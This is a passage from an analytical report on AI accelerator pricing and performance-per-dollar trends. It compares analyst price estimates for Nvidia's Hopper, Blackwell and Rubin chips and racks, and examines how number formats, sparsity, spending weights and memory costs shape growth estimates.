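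This error would change the estimated growth rate only slightly, because it affects one price in eighteen years of data. Growth from $1,300 in 2007 to $55,000 in 2025 is 23.1% a year, and replacing the last price with $43,000 lowers the rate to 21.5%. The long period would not reduce the effect of a bias that grew over time, such as a shift from recording the prices of bare cards to recording shares of a server's price.

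### Price cuts after launch

The regressions use only release prices, and a chip's price can move in the opposite direction after release. Epoch AI's central estimates of Hopper's price fell 17% in two years, from $30,700 in 2023 to $28,200 in 2024 and $25,600 in 2025. The H20's price fell from about $12,200 in 2024 to $11,400 in 2025.

The H100's price probably fell further than the Hopper average, because that average includes the more expensive H200. At least one analyst expected the H200 to make up most Hopper sales from mid-2024. If half of the Hopper chips sold in 2025 were H200s, and each cost $4,000 more than an H100, the average H100 cost about $23,600, or 23% less than in 2023.

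In 2025 the price of Nvidia's newest chip, Blackwell, rose while the price of the older Hopper fell. Both trends are useful to a buyer, but a forecaster who averages prices across everything Nvidia sold that year will mostly measure how fast customers switched from Hopper to Blackwell.

Forecasts should not extend Hopper's price decline of about 9% a year into 2026. Nvidia has not published a Hopper price for the year, but sellers have little reason to discount the chips when owners can earn more from them than when they were new. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Nvidia was also still selling the chips, including $2.4 billion worth to China in the quarter to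 25 October.

Blackwell may not be following Hopper's pattern either. Apple reportedly paid $3.7–4 million per GB300 rack, or $51,000–55,000 per GPU. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, published in August 2026 by the newsletter Data Gravity, reviews recent purchase orders for GB300 racks and finds a price of just under $5 million, or $69,000 per GPU. It adjusts the figures slightly to protect the buyer's identity and describes the orders as small, so a large customer would pay less. But Apple is not one of the giant cloud buyers, and order size alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 25–35%.

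### Rival estimates for Rubin

Analysts agree on the price of a bare Rubin GPU and disagree widely on the price of the rack around it.

| Estimate | Date | Product | Price per rack | GPUs per rack | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of Tom's Hardware | March 2026 | Rubin | $5–7 million | 72 | $69,000–97,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | Spring 2026 | Rubin | $7.8 million | 72 | $108,000 |
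| Bernstein | June 2026 | Rubin | $9.1 million | 72 | $126,000 |
| Bank of America | July 2026 | Rubin | $6 million | 72 | $83,000 |
| Bank of America | July 2026 | Rubin Ultra | $21 million | 144 | $146,000 |

PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* gives Morgan Stanley's total to the dollar. Other estimates for the same machine are more than a million dollars above and below it, so only the first digit means much.

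Part of the disagreement is about dates. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein expects HBM to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027 and Nvidia to pass the increase on. Bank of America assumes about $18. A Rubin rack holds 20,736 GB, so this difference accounts for about $700,000 of the $3.1 million gap between the two banks' estimates. Bernstein's figure is better read as a forecast for racks delivered in 2027 than as a price for the first ones. Storage also affects the price. The $5–7 million quotes include about $1 million of flash storage, which a Blackwell rack mostly lacks.

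Nvidia's reported sales do not yet establish the price of a Rubin rack. The company took in nearly $20 billion from its first production shipments of Rubin in the quarter to 25 October 2026, Observer reports, but gave no unit count. That revenue would mean about 4,000 racks and 288,000 GPUs at $5 million a rack, or about 2,200 racks and 158,000 GPUs at $9.1 million. A unit count from Nvidia, like the one it gave for Hopper, would narrow the price range. Until then, the GB300 purchase orders are the closest available evidence of a transaction price for a current rack, though they are for the previous product.

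### A rack is not a fixed unit

At $21 million, a Rubin Ultra rack costs 3.5 times Bank of America's figure for a Rubin rack. MPAK (2026), in *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*, puts a Blackwell Ultra rack at about $4 million, which makes the increase from that generation more than fivefold. Bank of America's breakdown lists 576 GB of HBM per GPU and 82,944 GB per rack, which implies 144 GPUs, twice as many as in either of the other racks. The price per GPU therefore rises less, to about 1.75 times Rubin's and 2.6 times Blackwell Ultra's.

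Nvidia puts the number of chips in a rack in the product's name, but it has changed what it counts as a chip. The 72 in "GB200 NVL72" is the number of packages. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that it would count dies from Rubin onwards (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*). The first Rubin rack became the "NVL144", although it still had 72 packages. By 2026 Nvidia had apparently gone back to counting packages, and was selling the rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72, with "72 Rubin GPUs".

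| Rack | Name announced in 2025 | Name in 2026 | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra | NVL72 | NVL72 | 72 |
| Rubin | NVL144 | NVL72 | 72 |
| Rubin Ultra | NVL576 | NVL144 | 144 |

"NVL144" has thus referred to two different machines, which may explain an odd price quote. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives a price of up to $8.8 million for a Rubin NVL72, but the article gives the range of $7–8.8 million for the "NVL144 VR300", the Rubin Ultra rack. Dividing by 144 gives $49,000–61,000 per GPU, which would make a Rubin Ultra rack cheaper per GPU than an ordinary Rubin rack and less than half as expensive as Bank of America expects. Dividing by 72 gives $97,000–122,000, close to the Morgan Stanley and Bernstein figures. Someone probably saw a quote for the ordinary Rubin rack under its 2025 name and took it for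 the price of the larger machine. If so, the headline happens to be correct, and the $8.8 million belongs among the Rubin estimates.

Rubin Ultra's price per package isn't fully comparable either, because the package may be bigger. In the 2025 plan, each package held four dies instead of two. On that design, Rubin Ultra would cost less per die than Rubin, about $36,000 against $42,000 at Bank of America's prices. But that plan had 1,024 GB of HBM per package, not 576 GB, so the design may have changed since. With two dies per package, Rubin Ultra would cost $73,000 per die. The $21 million is a forecast, and Nvidia could still change the product. In spring 2026 it had not yet sent the design to the factory, and Tom's Hardware expected systems only in the second half of 2028.

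### How much more Rubin costs than the GB300

Published estimates imply that Rubin costs 12% to 57% more than Blackwell Ultra, depending on the price used for Blackwell Ultra. Morgan Stanley's breakdown, reported by Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, puts the GPUs in a GB300 rack at about $2.5 million, or $35,000 each, and Rubin at $55,000, which is 57% more. Epoch AI's range for the GB300 is $38,000 to $49,000, so the same $55,000 is 45% more than the bottom of the range and 12% more than the top.

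Epoch AI's range and Morgan Stanley's GPU prices do not cover the same components. Mujtaba describes Morgan Stanley's memory line as HBM plus the processors' ordinary memory, which would mean the GPU line excludes HBM. Tom's Hardware interprets the memory line as ordinary memory and storage, with HBM counted separately, but the figures fit Mujtaba's description better. The memory line for a GB300 rack is $374,000. The HBM in such a rack costs about $233,000 at Bank of America's price for Blackwell's memory, and Tom's Hardware puts the ordinary memory in a Blackwell rack at $136,000, for a total of about $369,000.

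Including HBM raises Morgan Stanley's GB300 figure from $35,000 to about $38,000, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and the Rubin figure to about $60,000. The increase from GB300 to Rubin is then 58%, almost unchanged, because memory adds a similar proportion to both. The error comes from comparing a price that includes memory with one that doesn't.

| GB300 price | Rubin price | Increase |
|---|---|---|
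| $35,000, without HBM | $55,000, without HBM | 57% |
| $38,000, with HBM | $60,000, with HBM | 58% |
| $38,000–49,000, with HBM | $55,000, without HBM | 12–45% (mismatched) |
| $43,000, middle of Epoch AI's range | $60,000–70,000, with HBM | 40–63% |
| $47,000, from the 2026 purchase orders | $60,000–70,000, with HBM | 28–49% |

The $47,000 figure comes from dividing Data Gravity's $3.4 million for the GPU modules in one rack by 72. It serves a different purpose from the other GB300 prices. A buyer choosing between Rubin and the GB300 in late 2026 should compare Rubin's price with the GB300's current price, which gives an increase of perhaps a third to a half. Launch prices are better for measuring the trend across generations, and a fair range for that increase is 40–63%.

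The problem is worse for whole racks. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a Rubin rack is nearly double its $4 million estimate for a GB300 rack, but only 56% more than the $5 million in the purchase orders. The source who quoted Tom's Hardware $5–7 million for Rubin also quoted $6–6.5 million for the GB300, which would mean almost no increase. That GB300 quote is probably too high, since the purchase orders were at least $1 million lower, and any growth rate calculated from it would then be too low.

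## Comparing generations by performance per dollar

A Rubin GPU costs about 1.5 times as much as a GB300. In 16-bit arithmetic it is 1.6 times as fast, so a dollar buys about as much computing as before. In 8-bit arithmetic it is 3.5 times as fast, so a dollar buys more than twice as much. Both results are correct, but a forecaster who uses the 8-bit figure will get a hardware cost about half that of one who uses the 16-bit figure.

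The comparison depends on the number format and on whether forecasters use a chip's peak speed or the speed it reaches in practice, whether arithmetic or memory limits the job, and whether they average over the chips on offer or those customers bought.

### Number formats and sparsity

Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so an analyst who compares an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 4 will mistake the change of format for progress in hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues find this problem in "Huang's law", a rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive. According to its 2024 version, Nvidia's chips became 1,000 times faster in eight years, or 138% a year. That figure compares the P100's 19 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits with Blackwell's 20,000 trillion at 4 bits.

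The Blackwell figure also counts sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Dividing by four for the number format and by two for sparsity leaves a gain of about 130 times, or 84% a year. Future chips cannot repeat the move from 16 bits to 4, because few bits are left to remove.

Training comparisons should use "dense" speeds, which leave sparsity out. In *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report on the new system, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) say that few developers adopted sparsity, because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate. Nvidia's data sheets often list the higher speeds with sparsity. In a footnote to an early H100 sheet, Nvidia (2024) notes that the starred speeds are halved without it.

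Nvidia's listed speeds also assume sparsity for some products but not others. At 16 bits, Nvidia lists 360,000 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity for a GB300 rack and 288,000 trillion without sparsity for a Rubin rack. Rubin is 60% faster when both are measured on the same basis, although the listed figures make it look a fifth slower.

Some widely used charts measure 32-bit speed, including Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which notes that training typically uses faster number formats. At 32 bits, the H100 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s and the GB200 reaches 80 trillion. Because the GB200 also has a higher price, it delivers 17% less performance per dollar than the H100 at 32 bits, but 76% more at 16 bits. Nvidia has focused on the formats that AI uses, so a 32-bit series misses most of the improvement.

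### Achieved speed and memory

Analysts mostly use peak speed because it is available for every chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates peak speed at the boost clock, which a chip can hold only briefly before it exceeds its power limit and slows down. Speed per dollar in a real training run also depends on utilisation.

Based on data-sheet speeds, a GB200 delivers 76% more 8-bit performance per dollar of chip cost than an H100. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, H100s ran at 39.5% utilisation in 8-bit training. A GB200 would need about 22% utilisation to match their performance per dollar. At 30% utilisation, its advantage would be a third rather than 76%.

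Memory can also limit a chip's speed. Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from its HBM, and a simple model of the limit is

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × FLOP per byte read)

During training, thousands of tokens pass through the model together, and the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. It therefore does many operations per byte it reads, so arithmetic speed usually limits training. Jobs that read a lot of data for each calculation depend on bandwidth instead, and progress has been much slower for them.

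Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar rose 40.8% a year across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, while memory capacity per dollar rose 9.0% and bandwidth per dollar 7.8%. For the top chip of each year, capacity per dollar rose 5.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar 5.6%. HBM improved both capacity and bandwidth, but the GPUs that carry it also cost more, which cancelled much of the gain. Over five years, annual growth of 40.8% and 7.8% would multiply speed per dollar by 5.5 and bandwidth per dollar by less than 1.5.

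The memory trends are also less regular than the speed trend. Release date explains 90% of the variation in the log of 16-bit speed per dollar, but only 46% for memory capacity and 40% for memory bandwidth.

### Trends across the chips on offer

The older estimates treat each chip model as one data point. In 2022 Epoch AI combined two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch fitted a line to the GPUs' 32-bit speed per dollar and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

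Most of those GPUs never trained a notable model. For the 26 that Epoch AI could match to chips used in machine-learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a wide interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years because there were so few chips. Epoch AI preferred the slower figure of about 2.5 years because it suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, which would make the machine-learning trend steeper even if hardware had improved no faster. For a third group, the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

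Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 40.8% a year, a doubling about every two years. Their sample is narrower, and they measure 16-bit speed. They give two reasons why their rate is higher than the 30% a year that Epoch AI found in later work on machine-learning hardware. Epoch AI included 170 devices of many kinds, some of them seldom used, and it analysed Nvidia's Tensor Cores, which are specialised for matrix multiplication, separately from the ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to Tensor Core speeds as soon as a chip has them, because silicon used for one kind of core can't be used for the other.

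| Study | Chips | Measure of speed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| The same | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

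The last row is adjusted for inflation and the row above it is not, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

### Weighting by what customers bought

Epoch AI's series from August 2026 weights chips by sales instead. For each quarter Q, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (performance of chip i × units of i sold in Q) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units of i sold in Q)

where Σ means a sum over all the chips. The result equals the average of the chips' individual scores, weighted by spending. For the last quarter of 2025, with an H100 at its 2025 price scored as 1, the calculation is:

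| Chip | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Score | Spending × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.30 |
| GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.63 |
| Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.87 |
| TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.58 |
| Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.78 |
| Total | 60.12 | | 139.77 |

Dividing 139.77 by 60.12 gives 2.32. Weighting the six rows equally would raise this to 2.96, because the TPU and Trainium, for which Epoch AI uses procurement cost, would count as much as the GB300.

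The same calculation for early 2023 gives 0.92. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarters and got growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year while Blackwell replaced Hopper.

A series weighted by spending measures what the average dollar bought, which can change for reasons unrelated to chip design. The H20, a slowed-down Hopper chip for China, scores only 0.32. Chinese buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025 and nothing by the fourth, after the US export ban. Between those quarters, the average score rose 45%. Excluding the H20 from both quarters reduces the rise to 33%, so about a quarter of the improvement, measured in logarithms, came from the export ban.

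The prices behind the scores are also simplified. Epoch AI lowers the H100's price each year but holds every other chip's price fixed, so the GB200's rise from 1.72 to 1.76 during 2025 is due only to inflation. Changes to sales estimates can also affect the average. In January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI revised its estimates to assume that Google had switched to newer TPUs sooner. This raised estimated TPU computing capacity by 36% but estimated cost by only 2.7%, so the estimated price-performance of Google's purchases improved by about a third. The effect on the whole series is limited because TPUs are a small part of total spending.

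### The GB300's score depends on 4-bit arithmetic

Epoch AI's scores use Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export rules. It is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the number format. When formats give different results, the rules require using the highest. If halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, every format gives the same result, so the analyst does not have to choose one.

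Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion FLOP/s at 8-bit precision with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without. Multiplying the figure without sparsity by 8 bits gives 15,832 trillion bit-operations per second, or 609 billion per dollar at a price of $26,000.

Nvidia lists 720,000 trillion FLOP/s for a GB200 rack at both 8 bits and 4 bits, but the 8-bit figure includes sparsity, while the 4-bit figure, the second of two that Nvidia lists, does not. Per GPU, the dense speeds are 2,500 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 and 10,000 trillion at 4, matching SemiAnalysis's figures. Multiplying each speed by its bit width gives 40,000 trillion bit-operations per second in all three formats. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a price range of $33,000–42,000, whose geometric mean is $37,230. Dividing 40,000 trillion by that price gives 1,074 billion bit-operations per second per dollar, or 1.76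 times the H100, which exactly matches Epoch AI's score.

The GB300 breaks the pattern. Its dense speed is still 2,500 trillion at 16 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8, but 15,000 trillion at 4. The 4-bit speed is therefore three times the 8-bit speed, and Total Processing Performance is 60,000 trillion at 4 bits and only 40,000 trillion in the other formats. Epoch AI's 2.33 comes from the 60,000, at a price of about $42,300. (The geometric mean of its published price range is slightly higher, $43,150, and would give 2.28.)

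| Performance per dollar, H100 = 1 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's score | 1.76 | 2.33 |
| 16-bit | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| 8-bit | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| 4-bit, against the H100's 8-bit speed | 3.5 | 4.7 |

The GB300 delivers 32% more computing per dollar than the GB200 at 4 bits, but 12% less at 8 or 16 bits. Because it is no faster at 8 or 16 bits, any price premium over the GB200 makes it worse value in those formats. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* also describes the upgrade as one of 4-bit speed and memory. A developer training in 8 bits might still prefer the GB300 because its usable memory is about 50% larger, which can allow bigger batches and perhaps better utilisation.

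The GB300 made up more than half of spending by late 2025, so its score affects the whole trend. Scoring it at 8 bits lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.32 to 1.91, no higher than in the quarter before. Fitting the same kind of trend to the twelve quarters then gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

### Rubin at each format

Rubin departs from the pattern in a different place, running 16-bit arithmetic 60% faster than the GB200 but 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of the Tensor Cores for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but not for 16-bit, so the 16-bit gain comes from more cores and a faster clock.

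Nvidia lists the dense speed of each Rubin GPU as 4,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, 17,500 trillion at 8-bit and 35,000 trillion at 4-bit. The comparison below uses a price of $42,300 for the GB300 and $65,000 for Rubin, which is the middle of the $60,000–70,000 range for a module with its memory.

| Performance per dollar | Rubin, H100 = 1 | Rubin, GB300 = 1 | Range at $60,000–70,000, GB300 = 1 |
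|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's method | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 16-bit | 1.6 | 1.04 | 0.97–1.13 |
| 8-bit | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.1–2.5 |
| 4-bit | 7.1 | 1.5 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Memory capacity | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |

Rubin has about as much memory as the GB300 but costs much more, so its memory capacity per dollar is about a third lower. Nvidia has also lowered Rubin's stated bandwidth, from 22 terabytes per second for each GPU in an earlier table reproduced by Wccftech to 19.2 on its current page. Chu and colleagues had expected the first chips to fall short of 22 because memory makers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted. Scores for an unreleased chip should be recalculated once it ships.

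The number format affects the result more than price uncertainty does, if the analyst compares the same product each time. At Morgan Stanley's GPU prices, as Mujtaba reports them, performance per dollar rises 2% at 16 bits and 123% at 8 bits, close to the results above. At the bank's prices for whole racks, reported by Tom's Hardware, it falls 18% at 16 bits and rises only 79% at 8 bits. At Bernstein's higher price estimate for a Rubin rack, reported by Zafar, the 8-bit gain is 54%.

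8-bit training is the sensible base case for frontier models in 2026. Epoch AI believes major AI laboratories now widely train in 8-bit formats, so it uses 8-bit speeds when it counts computing capacity in "H100 equivalents". The evidence for 4-bit training is weaker. Chu and colleagues read Rubin's design as a sign that Nvidia expects most training to move to 8 and 4 bits, but Nvidia's expectations do not show what its customers are doing.

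An 8-bit run also keeps some of its calculations at higher precision, and on Rubin those are expensive. Suppose a fifth of the operations stay at 16 bits. The average time per operation is then the weighted sum of the times at each speed:

Rubin: 0.2 ÷ 4,000 + 0.8 ÷ 17,500, which works out at 10,400 trillion FLOP/s

GB300: 0.2 ÷ 2,500 + 0.8 ÷ 5,000, which works out at 4,200 trillion FLOP/s

When a fifth of the work is done in 16-bit, Rubin is 2.5 times as fast instead of 3.5, and its gain in performance per dollar falls from 2.3 times to 1.6. That fifth takes up more than half of the chip's time.

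### Cost per token is a measure of serving

Nvidia advertises much larger gains than these, saying that Rubin cuts the cost per million tokens to a tenth of Blackwell's. The figure is for inference, which means running a trained model, and it applies to one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, with inputs of 32,000 tokens and outputs of 8,000. The comparison is with the GB200 in "highly interactive" use, where each user gets answers quickly.

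A model writes an answer one token at a time and has to read its active parameters from memory for each token. An 8-bit parameter occupies one byte, and using it for one token takes about two FLOP. Rubin can do about 900 FLOP in the time it reads one byte, so a chip writing for a single user would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. Serving about 450 users together would keep them busy, ignoring the memory needed for each user's text, but every user would wait longer. Cost per token therefore depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the links between chips and how fast the seller wants answers to appear. In training, no user is waiting for the next token, and the chip can process enough text at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

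The claimed tenfold improvement is larger than any single hardware improvement. Rubin has 2.4 times the GB200's bandwidth and 3.5 times its dense 8-bit speed. If the tenfold figure accounts for Rubin's higher price, each GPU would have to produce about 17 times as many tokens. Software and the choice of test conditions probably explain much of the difference.

Nvidia makes a smaller claim for training on the same page. It projects that Rubin would need a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month. At 1.75 times the price per GPU, those GPUs would cost 44% as much. Performance per dollar would be about 2.3 times as high, which is much closer to the data-sheet results than to ten times. The projection also assumes slightly better utilisation than on the GB200, since Rubin's dense speed at 8 or 4 bits is only 3.5 times as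 high. Tom's Hardware reported 3.5 times as the training figure when Nvidia launched the system.

Earlier generations had a similar gap between advertised gains and raw chip speed. Nvidia said the GB200 was 30 times as fast as the H100 at serving a large model and 4 times as fast at training one, although its dense 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. For the GB300, Nvidia advertises a 50-fold rise in "AI factory output" over Hopper. It calculates this by multiplying a tenfold gain in speed per user by a fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt, with the GB300 running at 4 bits and the H100 at 8. Training forecasts should not use any of these serving figures.

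Rubin's headline speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for 4-bit inference needs similar care because Nvidia marks it as sparse. Chu and colleagues say the chip now detects zeros in the data instead of forcing values to zero, which should preserve accuracy. But how close its speed gets to the listed figure depends on how many zeros the data contains. Many engineers doubt that this method will work well.

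### A trend or one product launch

Epoch AI's twelve quarters of data contain only one complete change of generation, from Hopper to Blackwell, so the estimated growth in performance per dollar depends on how much of that change the chosen period includes. A trend fitted to the data through the third quarter of 2024, before Blackwell shipped, gives about 10% a year, while one fitted from that quarter to the end of 2025 gives 97%. The estimate also depends on the method. Over the full period, the fitted trend gives 49% a year, but comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40%.

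These data are consistent with two explanations. Price-performance might be growing at about 49% a year, with the improvement arriving in bursts because Nvidia releases chips in generations. Or it might have jumped once, and the next jump could be smaller or take longer. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data from several launches, and Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the same quarters, which include only one.

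Del Sozzo and colleagues' data cover many generations, which makes their growth rate less sensitive to any one of them. But the longer period includes changes that Nvidia can make only once. It added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, which together made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster. Buyers benefited from these changes, but without that tenfold gain, growth of 40.8% a year over 18 years would have been about 24%. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past rates will continue, since they think shorter number formats and multi-die chips may soon yield less.

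Rubin provides a second launch to compare, but the growth rate in performance per dollar depends on which earlier chip is the baseline. At 8-bit precision, Rubin delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, which began shipping about 15 months earlier. That is growth of more than 90% a year. The GB200, which began shipping in late 2024, offered more 8-bit performance per dollar than the GB300. From the GB200 to Rubin, performance per dollar doubled in a little under two years, or about 45% a year.

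## Why accelerator prices rise or hold steady

How fast performance per dollar grows after Rubin depends partly on what the next chips cost. Whether the past price trend continues depends on why prices rose. A chip that costs more because memory is scarce may get cheaper once memory makers catch up with demand, but one that costs more because it contains twice as much silicon will go on costing more.

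A chip's price is its production cost plus the seller's gross profit. Production cost is the quantity of each part times its unit price, added up over all the parts. A price rise therefore splits into three:

more hardware = Σ (new quantity − old quantity) × old unit price

dearer components = Σ new quantity × (new unit price − old unit price)

larger margin = price rise − the other two

The margin is the least certain of these, because it absorbs every error in the estimates of price and cost.

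### From the H100 to the B200

Nvidia usually fits more transistors into a new chip by moving to a finer manufacturing process. Patel and colleagues explain that Blackwell was Nvidia's first data-centre GPU made without such a move, because TSMC's first 3-nanometre process had problems. Nvidia stayed on the 4-nanometre process it had used for Hopper and doubled the amount of silicon in each GPU.

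Epoch AI puts the H200's production cost at $3,480. Subtracting about $1,000 for its extra memory gives roughly $2,500 for the H100, compared with $6,400 for the B200.

| Part | H100 | B200 | Due to more hardware | Due to dearer components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | $450 | $900 | $450 | $0 |
| HBM | $1,100 | $2,900 | $1,600 | $200 |
| Packaging, failed packages, board and tests | $950 | $2,600 | $1,350 | $300 |
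| Total | $2,500 | $6,400 | $3,400 | $500 |

The H100 column is approximate. It assumes that one H100 die costs half as much as the B200's pair, and that memory cost $14 per GB for the H100 and $15 for the B200. The last $950 is the remainder. The $300 for more expensive packaging reflects the B200's newer version of CoWoS, which Epoch AI prices at $17,000 per packaging wafer, compared with $12,000 for the older version. That $300 could also count as better hardware, since the newer process can hold a larger package. Failed packages count as hardware because they use up dies and memory.

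On these figures, nearly 90% of the increase in production cost came from putting more into each chip. How much Nvidia's margin added to the price depends on which prices the forecaster compares.

| Comparison | Price rise | More hardware | Dearer components | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in 2023 ($30,700) to B200 at $30,000 | −$700 | $3,400 | $500 | −$4,600 |
| H100 in 2023 to B200 at $35,000 | $4,300 | $3,400 | $500 | $400 |
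| H100 in 2023 to B200 at $40,000 | $9,300 | $3,400 | $500 | $5,400 |
| H100 in 2025 ($23,600) to B200 at $35,000 | $11,400 | $3,400 | $500 | $7,500 |

If the B200 sold for the middle of its price range, its price rose by about as much as its cost, so Nvidia earned about $28,000 of gross profit per chip in both generations. Its gross margin fell from 92% to 82%. But the price range is wide enough that gross profit per chip could have risen or fallen by $5,000.

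The last row applies to a buyer choosing between the two chips in 2025, when the H100 had become cheaper, which made the premium larger. Most of that premium went to Nvidia.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Processor wafers have become more expensive, but they are too small a part of the total cost to matter much. Epoch AI's median estimates are $17,500 for a wafer from the 5-nanometre family, which includes Blackwell's process, and $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. At the same yield, this difference would add about $130 to the cost of a $900 pair of dies. Wafers were not especially scarce either. AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, and Apple alone probably bought more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

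Packaging was the bottleneck earlier. Those four companies took 98–99% of CoWoS supply around the end of 2024. TSMC then roughly doubled its capacity in a year, and their share fell to about 84% by late 2025.

By contrast, the four companies' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) use rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that HBM also rose from 52% of their spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Most of that increase in spending share came from more memory per chip, since the B300 carries 288 GB and the H100 carries 80 GB.

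In 2026, rising memory prices became the main cause of higher accelerator prices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose 90–95% in the first quarter and that analysts projected another 58–63% in the second. Together, those increases would triple the price in six months. HBM rose much less, by close to 20% for the year, because Samsung and SK hynix had set the 2026 price before the year began.

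That gap probably won't last. A gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and memory makers can choose which to produce. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a contract price of $12–16 per GB for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. To earn as much revenue from the same wafer, a memory maker would have to charge $48–64 per GB for HBM. Bank of America's figure of $18 per GB for Rubin's memory is about a third of that, while Bernstein's forecast of $53 for 2027 falls within the range. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the extra cost of stacking HBM and the value of a steady customer, but it makes Bernstein's forecast look less extreme than a comparison with today's HBM contracts does.

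### From the GB300 to Rubin

For Rubin, Nvidia changed the quality of the parts more than their number. Chu and colleagues describe a chip that still has two maximum-size dies and eight stacks of HBM, with the same 288 GB as the GB300. The dies move to a 3-nanometre process, the input/output circuits move to separate small dies, and the package gets a more elaborate lid and a stiffener.

With the price of HBM included, Morgan Stanley's GPU prices rise from $38,000 for the GB300 to $60,000 for Rubin if Bank of America's HBM price is used, or $70,000 if Bernstein's is used.

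| Part of the increase | HBM at $18 per GB | HBM at $53 per GB |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer HBM | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| Dearer wafers | $100 | $100 |
| Gross profit, plus new hardware of unknown cost | $19,900 | $19,900 |
| Total | $22,000 | $32,000 |

The small dies and the new lid probably cost no more than a couple of thousand dollars, so most of the $19,900 would be extra gross profit. If the calculation starts from the $47,000 that small buyers paid for a GB300 in 2026, the remainder falls to about $11,000.

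Even the smaller figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast that its overall margin will fall by about three percentage points as Rubin shipments grow. A fall would be surprising if each Rubin chip earned the company an extra $11,000–20,000 at little extra cost. Early buyers may be paying less than the analysts' prices, or Nvidia's memory may already cost more than $18 per GB. In either case, the split for Rubin is only a rough estimate.

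HBM4, the version in Rubin, costs more per gigabyte than the GB300's memory but is more than twice as fast. At $18 per GB, it may well be cheaper per unit of bandwidth. The split above still counts the whole increase in price per gigabyte as inflation, which suits forecasts of training costs because arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, usually limits training.

Memory for the whole rack rose far more than memory for the GPU. Morgan Stanley's totals for the GB300 and Rubin racks both seem to include HBM.

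| Memory in one rack | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $233,000 | $373,000 | Higher price per GB |
| Memory for the CPUs | $136,000 | $408,000 | Three times as much |
| Flash storage | Almost none | About $1 million | New in the rack |
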